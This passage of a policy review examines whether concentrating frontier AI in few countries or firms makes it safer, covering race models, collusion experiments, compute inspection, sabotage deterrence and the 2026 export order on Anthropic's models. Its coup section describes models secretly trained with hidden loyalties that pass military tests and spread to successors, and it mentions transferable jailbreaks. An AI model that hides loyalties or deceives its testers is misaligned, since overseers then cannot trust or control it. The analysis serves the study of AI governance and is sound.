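$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

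or zero if μ is at least *en*. Enmity and the number of teams matter only through their product, so two teams with *e* at 1 are as dangerous as four with *e* at 0.5. Two hostile governments could therefore be worse than several friendly ones.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors raise the risk. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of mental work. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so the firm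 may as well try to win.

The model also complicates the case for restricting compute. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can then put resources into both speed and safety.

### A common rule for every lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs choose how much of their compute to use to make models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability.

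| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and then adjusted the rewards for speed until they did. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The model is therefore useful for comparing the forces that drive a race, but not for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

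In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it sufficiently lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Under a common rule, the reduction must be 0.0025 to make up for the loss from waiting. For one of three racing labs, it must be about 0.083, or 33 times as high. About 0.008 of this makes up for the loss from waiting, three times the amount under a common rule because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The other 0.075 is needed because waiting gives the lab's rivals a better chance of winning the market.

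Adding labs raises this requirement, to about 0.106 with four, if the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, but this is a numerical result and may not hold with other inputs.

Racing would also slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab immediately published all its findings. No lab could get ahead, because its research would advance everyone's models equally. Each lab would also take into account all the danger its research added, because it could reach the end sooner only by speeding up the whole industry. In practice, labs publish findings late and keep some private. Foreign rivals can also read what is published, so a government that asked its labs to publish everything would help the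 other country catch up.

Removing one competitor lowers the risk much less than binding all of them to a common rule. In the model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and the common rule lowers it by 69. Leaders of several American AI companies supported slower development in September 2026, but labs in the model would not keep a voluntary promise because each would gain by breaking it. If just one of three labs slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%.

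This supports the idea that concentration helps by putting more labs under the same law. However, a government that feared a foreign rival might allow only a short delay. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the common rule achieves about two-fifths of its full benefit.

### Why two is no guarantee

Two competitors may race or hold back, depending on the danger and on what each expects of the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. Whenever the leading firm's models are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

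Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, situations in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. Restraint means advancing only as fast as safety does. The example uses values from one of their illustrations: α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Hazard rate that racing creates | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or restraint |
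| Above (1 − *g*)α | above 1 | Restraint |

At intermediate levels of hazard, both firms would earn more if both held back, but neither can achieve this alone. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. Even at high hazard, a leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety may keep racing.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm sees its rival's models only when they are released, six months after they are finished. The rival can then race in secret for six months, and with *g* at 0.5 it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range, restraint can last only if this delay is short enough. American developers already create such a delay by keeping some finished models private. Fudenberg and Koh suggest independent evaluators inside companies as one way to shorten the delay.

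Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model, teams choose a safety level only once. Knowing that a rival is close tempts them to cut safety, and they can't punish cheating later. When firms can respond to each other, information also helps them enforce restraint.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, challenges the idea that bearing a larger share of the loss makes a country careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 80 to a country, and that each country's expected loss from a disaster is 200 whichever goes first. Racing then yields −120 and waiting yields −200. If the expected loss is 2,000 instead, racing yields −1,920 and waiting −2,000, so racing is still better by 80. The size of the disaster makes no difference because waiting doesn't prevent it.

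Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead anyway. If each country could be sure the other would stay out, both would get a payoff of zero, which is better than either outcome of the race. Tan points to an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two countries choose before the race begins and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Together, the two results suggest that an agreement is much easier to reach before either country believes the other is committed to racing.

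### How close the two rivals are

An agreement may be harder to keep between two equal countries than between a clear leader and a follower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Catching up takes longer than the original six-month lag because much of the follower's progress comes from copying, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to notice the cheating and restart its own programme.

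In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. A cheat whose rival finds out in time gets only 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches

$$\frac{3.2-2.5}{3.2-1.0}\approx 32\%$$

Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it misses most violations. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster the follower could catch up. It would need 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. The leader would have less time to respond and would have to pay for faster detection. In the example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the leader has less than 6.9 months to respond, which happens in month 19 of the pause.

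A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example. If adding a third country doubled each government's monitoring costs, the agreement would fail from the start unless the gains from cooperating also rose.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible. The benefit of a 24-month pause also depends on what happens afterwards. The pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, but only to 79% if the other country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too.

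*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that near-equality is dangerous. It models two states that either pause or race to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all economically useful work. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two states are nearly level, and both then race unless they think catastrophe would be bad enough. A larger gap isn't always safer, because the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing to overtake it. For some combinations of the gap and how bad catastrophe would be, both states would pause if they trusted each other to pause.

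China has far less compute than the United States and lags it by about seven months, so it is closer to the follower Gan describes than to an equal. If China caught up in compute, the number of countries at the frontier would stay the same, but an agreement between them would be harder to enforce.

### What experiments with people show

Economists have tested whether smaller groups cooperate more easily by asking participants to act as competing sellers. Each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The sellers earn more if they all limit production, but each can gain by producing more while the others hold to the limit, much as an AI developer can gain by speeding up while others wait.

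*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reports experiments on these markets with two to five sellers. Pairs sometimes cooperated. Groups of three usually produced about as much as theory predicts for sellers who each pursue their own profit, and groups of four or five never cooperated. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people and found that cooperation fell from two sellers to three and again from three to four.

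The temptation to cheat may explain much of this. In a simple market where price falls in a straight line as output rises, suppose *n* sellers agree to produce only as much as a monopoly would. A seller that breaks the agreement multiplies its profit, for as long as the others keep to it, by

$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{4n}$$

A seller gains 12.5% by cheating when there are two sellers and 80% when there are five. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes an experiment that kept both the incentives and how strongly the cooperative choice stood out the same for every group size. Under those conditions, the number of sellers had no direct effect on output or profit. For AI, this means having two countries instead of six would help only if it changed what each stood to gain by cheating or made it easier for them to see how to cooperate.

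In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that letting sellers communicate raised profits in groups of every size they tested. Governments can negotiate, so experiments without communication probably understate how well larger groups of countries could cooperate.

An experiment modelled on an AI race suggests that being behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but increased the chance of a setback for a participant who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

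Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. In the two fullest statistical models, the odds were nearly twice as high. Participants who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of those models.

These findings came from exploratory analysis, after the experiment's planned hypotheses had failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did participants' general attitude to risk. The setback affected only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both sides. Because everyone played in pairs, the experiment can't show whether more competitors would have behaved worse. Still, it gives some reason to worry about the follower in a two-country race.

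### Checking a limit through compute

Large data centers full of AI chips are harder to hide than ideas or code, so inspectors can find and count them. According to earlier work summarised in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compute is detectable and measurable, monitoring chips can help check compliance with rules on large training runs, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and training takes place only in data centers that inspectors have audited.

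Violations are much easier to detect when there are only a few large sites. Suppose inspectors visit five randomly chosen sites each month and always recognise forbidden training. They have a 65% chance of finding a violation that lasts a year if there are 60 sites, but only a 10% chance if there are 600, which is well below the 32% needed for deterrence in Gan's example.

The United States and China host about 82% of recently acquired AI compute, so those two governments could open most of it to inspection. Other countries would also have to admit inspectors, or either government could move forbidden work abroad.

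Undeclared chips are a larger problem, as the scale of smuggling into China shows. Developers can also split training across several smaller sites. As chips improve, a secret project of a given size becomes more capable.

An inspector who finds the right building may still not know what the chips are doing. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can also make models more capable. A limit on total training would be easier to check than a rule that allowed only safety work. But the large benefits in Gan's model of agreements come from pausing capability research while safety research continues, which would require inspectors to tell the two apart.

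Inspections can also expose secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan leaves out this risk, which could be high for AI because a data center may hold both a company's most valuable model and a government's military work.

### From firms to countries

Most of the evidence that smaller numbers make coordination easier is about firms, and applying it to countries is the weakest step in the argument. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China.

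The point about shared losses applies poorly to countries. If six equal firms merge into two, each has three times as much to lose, but if four of six countries leave the frontier, the remaining two have the same populations as before and would suffer the same losses in a catastrophe. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%. If each government counted only deaths among its own people, the two together would ignore nearly four-fifths of the victims of a worldwide disaster. If more countries joined an agreement, their governments would together count more of the victims.

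Companies can also race each other even when only a few countries are involved. Two countries with three labs each still have six labs racing until their governments act. Each government can set a common rule for its own labs, but it may speed them up instead, especially if it expects the other government to do so.

Governments also have more ways to fight than firms do, and no court can reliably force a powerful country to keep an agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models the United States and China as the only two competitors. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the basic version of the model the two countries sabotage each other.

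Having fewer countries helps most once their governments want an agreement, because there are fewer terms to negotiate and fewer places to inspect. Getting them to want one is a separate problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms switch from racing to restraint when the danger is high enough, with no change in the number of firms. For governments, shared evidence about the danger of racing may matter more than whether there are two of them or three.

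## The view that concentration makes AI less safe

When only one or two countries build frontier AI, few governments can notice a mistake or resist a country that pulls too far ahead. Critics of concentration expect harm from weak regulation, seizures of power, hostility between the leading countries, the exclusion of other countries, and faults that affect many users at once. Some of these harms come from having few countries and others from having few companies, so a remedy for one may not address another.

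### Regulators that depend on the companies they regulate

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. A government that uses a company's models in its armed forces and counts on the company to beat foreign rivals has its own reasons to regulate it leniently. The company may also be the regulator's main source of information. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and that they could set safety standards that pre-empt government rules.

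Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists deregulation among the foundations of American AI dominance. This is evidence that officials treat foreign competition as a reason for lighter rules, but it doesn't prove regulatory capture, because they might prefer light rules anyway.

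A government that depends on an AI company can still treat it harshly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though the American military was using Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran. But harsh treatment doesn't necessarily make a company's models safer.

Having few companies also makes a regulator's job easier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that rules for frontier AI need to cover only five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have 1 to 3 suppliers, while each civilian good that countries control because it could help make nuclear weapons has 6 to 59.

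A regulator's mistake is harder to fix when there is no other regulator. In 2019, foreign regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX before the American one did. As an invented example, suppose a regulator misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If a second regulator is equally good and tests independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. If the second accepts the first one's results, both still miss it 20% of the time. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulators, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites. That would provide an outside check without adding another country to the frontier, if the leading countries let the inspectors in.

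### Seizing power with AI

Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and these people sometimes refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that advanced AI could remove this restraint. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the president above all. A company executive might build models secretly loyal to the executive. Or a few people might keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack military systems.

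Secret loyalty could spread from one generation of models to the next. An executive could replace human researchers with AI systems that follow orders, and tell them to hide loyalty to the executive in the next model. That model would then help build the same loyalty into its successors. The armed forces could eventually buy a system that passes their tests but obeys the executive. The executive wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when others didn't intervene.

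A single frontier project makes this much easier. It would probably supply most military AI, and nobody else would have systems good enough to examine its models. Forethought expects the number of projects to shrink as costs rise, as automated research increases the leader's advantage, and as governments merge projects for security. It therefore recommends against a single national project unless other dangers make one necessary.

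Most of the evidence concerns what would be possible. Researchers have trained models to hide their goals until a trigger appears, but Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Secretly building it into a major model would also have taken much work that colleagues would notice. The danger grows as AI systems take over that work and fewer people watch how companies build their models.

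Having several competing projects would reduce the risk but not remove it, because executives and officials could still misuse their own systems. Forethought suggests that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, that armed forces buy from several suppliers, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust the AI completely, which would make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

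### How one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also dominate the others without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that advanced AI would let a country use its output to build more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times bigger. With this feedback, however, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

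$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. An economy's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output, so it grows twice as fast once it has doubled in size. In this invented example, *k* is 0.001, and two countries that don't trade start with outputs of 60 and 40, so they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year.

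| Year | Output of the larger country | Output of the smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the formula gives infinite output, so at best it describes a burst of growth before resources run short. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

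Trade changes who wins. Countries that trade extensively grow more like one economy, and the United States has only about 25% of world output, so the other 75% could band together and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States and its allies already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States might reach about 70% alone if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold. (Eight times 25% is impossible, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.)

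The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers, which would put the new machines in Germany. To keep the country's lead, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that shuts out authoritarian countries. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects copying to get much harder once AI systems do the research, because there would be no human staff to leak secrets or spy.

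This would be harder for a company than for a country. Forethought considers a company with $1 trillion of machines and a nine-month monopoly on advanced AI. If the machines could double in number every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion of them, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If doubling took a year, which was Forethought's original estimate for the period just after AI matches people, the company would have only $1.7 trillion. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

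### A contest in which restraint looks like defeat

Two rival states can frighten each other into taking risks that neither wants. In this security dilemma, each state's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was worse.

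They propose making any attempt to gain dominance likely to fail, through an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state watches the other's AI projects and sabotages any that appears close to a decisive lead, for instance because thousands of AI systems are designing their successors without human help. It might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then attack data centers through their networks, and use missiles only as a last resort. If both governments expect this, neither has much reason to try for dominance. To prevent misunderstandings, the governments would tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centers far from cities and eventually allow inspections.

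Whether the threat works depends on what a failed dash costs. Suppose success is worth *G* and a sabotaged attempt costs *C* more than never trying. The dash stops paying once the chance of sabotage exceeds

$$\frac{G}{G+C}$$

If *G* is 100, the threshold is 67% when *C* is 50 and 91% when *C* is 10. Three RAND researchers objected that *C* may be close to zero, because a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. A dash would then be worth trying however likely sabotage was. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage would still be useful, because a state that kept going would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

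The harder problem is knowing when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason for war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that counting a rival's chips can miss progress from better methods, as when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spying on a rival's progress can also look like an attempt to steal its secrets.

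False alarms could be common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 1% chance of being on the verge of dominance in a given month. Intelligence agencies would detect this 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months. Only about 15% of alarms would be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a project that wasn't close to dominance.

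The threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects may not be believable anyway. The United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might risk American dominance rather than attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons. He also points out that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on readiness to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that better defences could make covert sabotage impossible and leave only the threat of missiles.

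Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison with nuclear retaliation is misleading, and that sabotage is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which didn't depend on Iran attacking first. They also argue that vague threats can deter, and that fully automated AI research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. But the extra time helps only if the rival can see what is happening. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and the ability to sabotage it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that there must be a level of progress that others can detect and stop in time. Like inspections, sabotage gets harder if developers move to smaller or hidden sites, so it seems more likely to slow development temporarily than to provide lasting safety.

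Adding more countries to the frontier would not end this kind of contest, and it would give each government more chances of a false alarm. The danger comes from hostility and the belief that whoever develops advanced AI first will dominate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is behaving as if it believed this, and they warn that American talk of a race could lead China to start racing.

Restraint also looks less like defeat if a small lead isn't decisive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to both a sprint and a marathon, in which countries benefit from AI but also suffer from accidents and misuse. A country that lost the sprint could overtake one that recovered badly from its accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States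 to make its AI industry and armed forces harder to disable, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. A government confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first.

### Countries without a frontier developer

A worldwide AI disaster would also harm people outside the United States and China. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, observes that these people nonetheless have little say in how developers build and test AI or how governments regulate it. They can't vote out either country's government if it takes too many risks with AI.

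Countries without frontier AI may also lose the bargaining power to demand a say. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* assumes that AI will come to dominate economies and diplomacy, and argues that these countries could then permanently lose their economic and political leverage. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute during a dispute over taxes or content rules.

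Most countries lack the specialists, compute and pre-release access needed to test models. But a country can learn to test frontier AI without building it. Belfield's 2024 list of members of the international network of AI safety institutes includes the European Union and nine countries besides the United States, among them Britain, Singapore and Japan. Few of these members had a developer near the frontier. A company or its government can still refuse them access to models.

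Excluded countries have a reason to build their own systems, which would make frontier development less concentrated but not necessarily safer. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of releasing something that all the others consider too dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two developers and 26% with six. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone.

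Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI, which would give them a reason to accept limits. He also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier models together, which he thinks could be more legitimate than leaving the work to one state or a few large companies. Such a project would give Canada or Japan some influence, but it would do little for India or Nigeria unless they joined.

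### Faults that many users share

If every bank uses the same model, one fault can affect them all on the same day. Suppose there are 100 banks, and that each supplier's model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average one bank a year fails however many suppliers there are, but the failures are spread very differently:

| Suppliers | Banks using each | Chance that at least 20 banks fail in a year | Chance that all 100 fail in a year |
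|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 20 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 1 | practically zero | practically zero |

Going from one supplier to five makes a failure at 20 banks more likely, but it almost removes the chance that every bank fails together. This is a good trade if the surviving banks can keep the economy running. In the same RAND paper, Jackson warns that AI incidents could spread through infrastructure and supply chains, so users of one system could harm people who never chose it.

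The calculation assumes that the suppliers' faults are independent, but for AI they may not be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Andy Zou and others, who found that text designed to get past one model's safeguards could also work on other companies' models. Developers train on much of the same public text and copy each other's methods, and distillation may pass a stronger model's faults to models trained on its outputs. Ten companies might therefore offer much less protection than ten independent designs.

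Having few systems also has an advantage, because testers can examine each one more thoroughly and a single repair protects every user. This helps most with faults that testers can find in advance, while variety is more useful against the ones they miss. Forethought's advice to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers makes the most sense for armed forces, power grids and payment systems, where a total failure would be far worse than a partial one.

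### A second company or a second country

A government that worried about concentration could encourage another developer at home or welcome one abroad. The two choices help with different harms.

| Harm | Another company in the same country | A company in a second country |
|---|---|---|
| Weak regulation | The government depends less on either company, but may want both to win | A second regulator can check the first |
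| A company leader seizes power | The other company's AI can help detect or resist it | Little help inside the country |
| A head of state seizes power | Little help, as both companies answer to the same government | Limits what the new ruler can do abroad |
| One country outgrows the rest | Competition for foreign sales may spread technology | Helps if the second country keeps up |
| Security contest | No direct effect | Worse if the two countries are hostile |
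| Exclusion of other countries | No extra say | A choice of supplier, but no vote |
| Shared faults | Helps if the designs differ | Also protects against one government cutting off access |

The danger of a coup led by a company executive is therefore an argument for competition between companies, and that danger would remain even if every country had its own frontier developer. Fear of world domination is an argument for having a second country at the frontier, but a hostile second country can also start the kind of contest that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter.

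### Spending a lead on safety

Some people who fear a race prefer an even more concentrated frontier, with one careful leader. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra work on safety (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). For example, a leader that is a year ahead could spend six months on testing and still be first. Armstrong and colleagues' formal model of a race partly supports this argument, since a leader in the model takes more care the further ahead it is.

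American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but that lead belongs to the country as a whole. An American company that paused for seven months would probably fall behind another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The United States can use its lead to slow down only if the government makes all American developers slow down together. The lead could also disappear suddenly if China stole an American model, which Wildeford and Delaney think it could very likely do if it wanted to.

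The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Suppose its best estimate is seven months, with a standard deviation of three months. To be 95% sure of staying ahead, it could use only about two months of its lead for safety work, assuming errors follow a normal distribution and the rival's pace doesn't change. If the rival hides its progress, the estimate becomes less certain and the leader has to keep more of its lead in reserve. Better information about China's models could therefore give the United States more time for safety work without any new chips.

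Willingness to slow down is harder to count on. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about aligning superintelligence. They also doubt two of Aschenbrenner's other assumptions: that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that afterward either China would accept American terms or the United States could overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Even if the plan worked, an American monopoly could still help someone seize power in the United States.

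A government might make its caution more believable by stating in advance which test results would make it slow down, and by letting outsiders see the tests. Its companies would then find it harder to argue for one more release, and China would have some evidence that the government wanted its lead for safety. Without such a commitment, a rival has to plan for the possibility that the leader will use its lead to dominate.

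## What governments and companies did with a concentrated frontier in 2026

In 2026 an American government order led a company to withdraw two of the world's strongest AI models, and several chief executives competing to build such models called for slower progress. These events test both views about safety. If coordination is easier among a few governments and companies, they should have set lasting limits that covered every frontier developer. If concentration makes AI less safe, the limits should have depended on what a few people wanted and done little for anyone else.

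### The June order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it worried American officials. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that nothing in its section on these measures authorises a mandatory licence.

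The 30 days were a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order covers only models with strong hacking abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could escape its developer's control, isn't covered on those grounds alone. The review doesn't slow research, since a developer can work on its next model while officials examine the last one. But it may delay when foreign governments see finished models, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, a longer delay of that kind makes mutual restraint harder.

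### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Before the framework existed, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in America and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

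Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish its side.

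The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that could reach foreign military intelligence services. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

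On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to new safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances persuaded officials.

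Concentration made this possible. One government could remove both models worldwide in an evening because their developer was American. If a French company had offered an equally good model, foreign customers could have switched to it.

Whether the order made anyone safer is much less clear. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order removed two products but left the capability available. American control is also temporary, because one official American estimate put a Chinese model released in June only about four months behind in cyber skills. In the order's defence, a government that suspects a serious flaw in a system that can write working cyberattacks has good reason to stop it before investigating, and Anthropic did add safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that safety was the main motive. It calls the decision arbitrary because officials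 acted on a report, apparently from Amazon, rather than a formal test, and because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic.

The ban on foreign employees also kept some of Anthropic's own staff from using its best model for two weeks. The American lead depends partly on researchers from abroad, and repeated orders of this kind would give them a reason to work elsewhere.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

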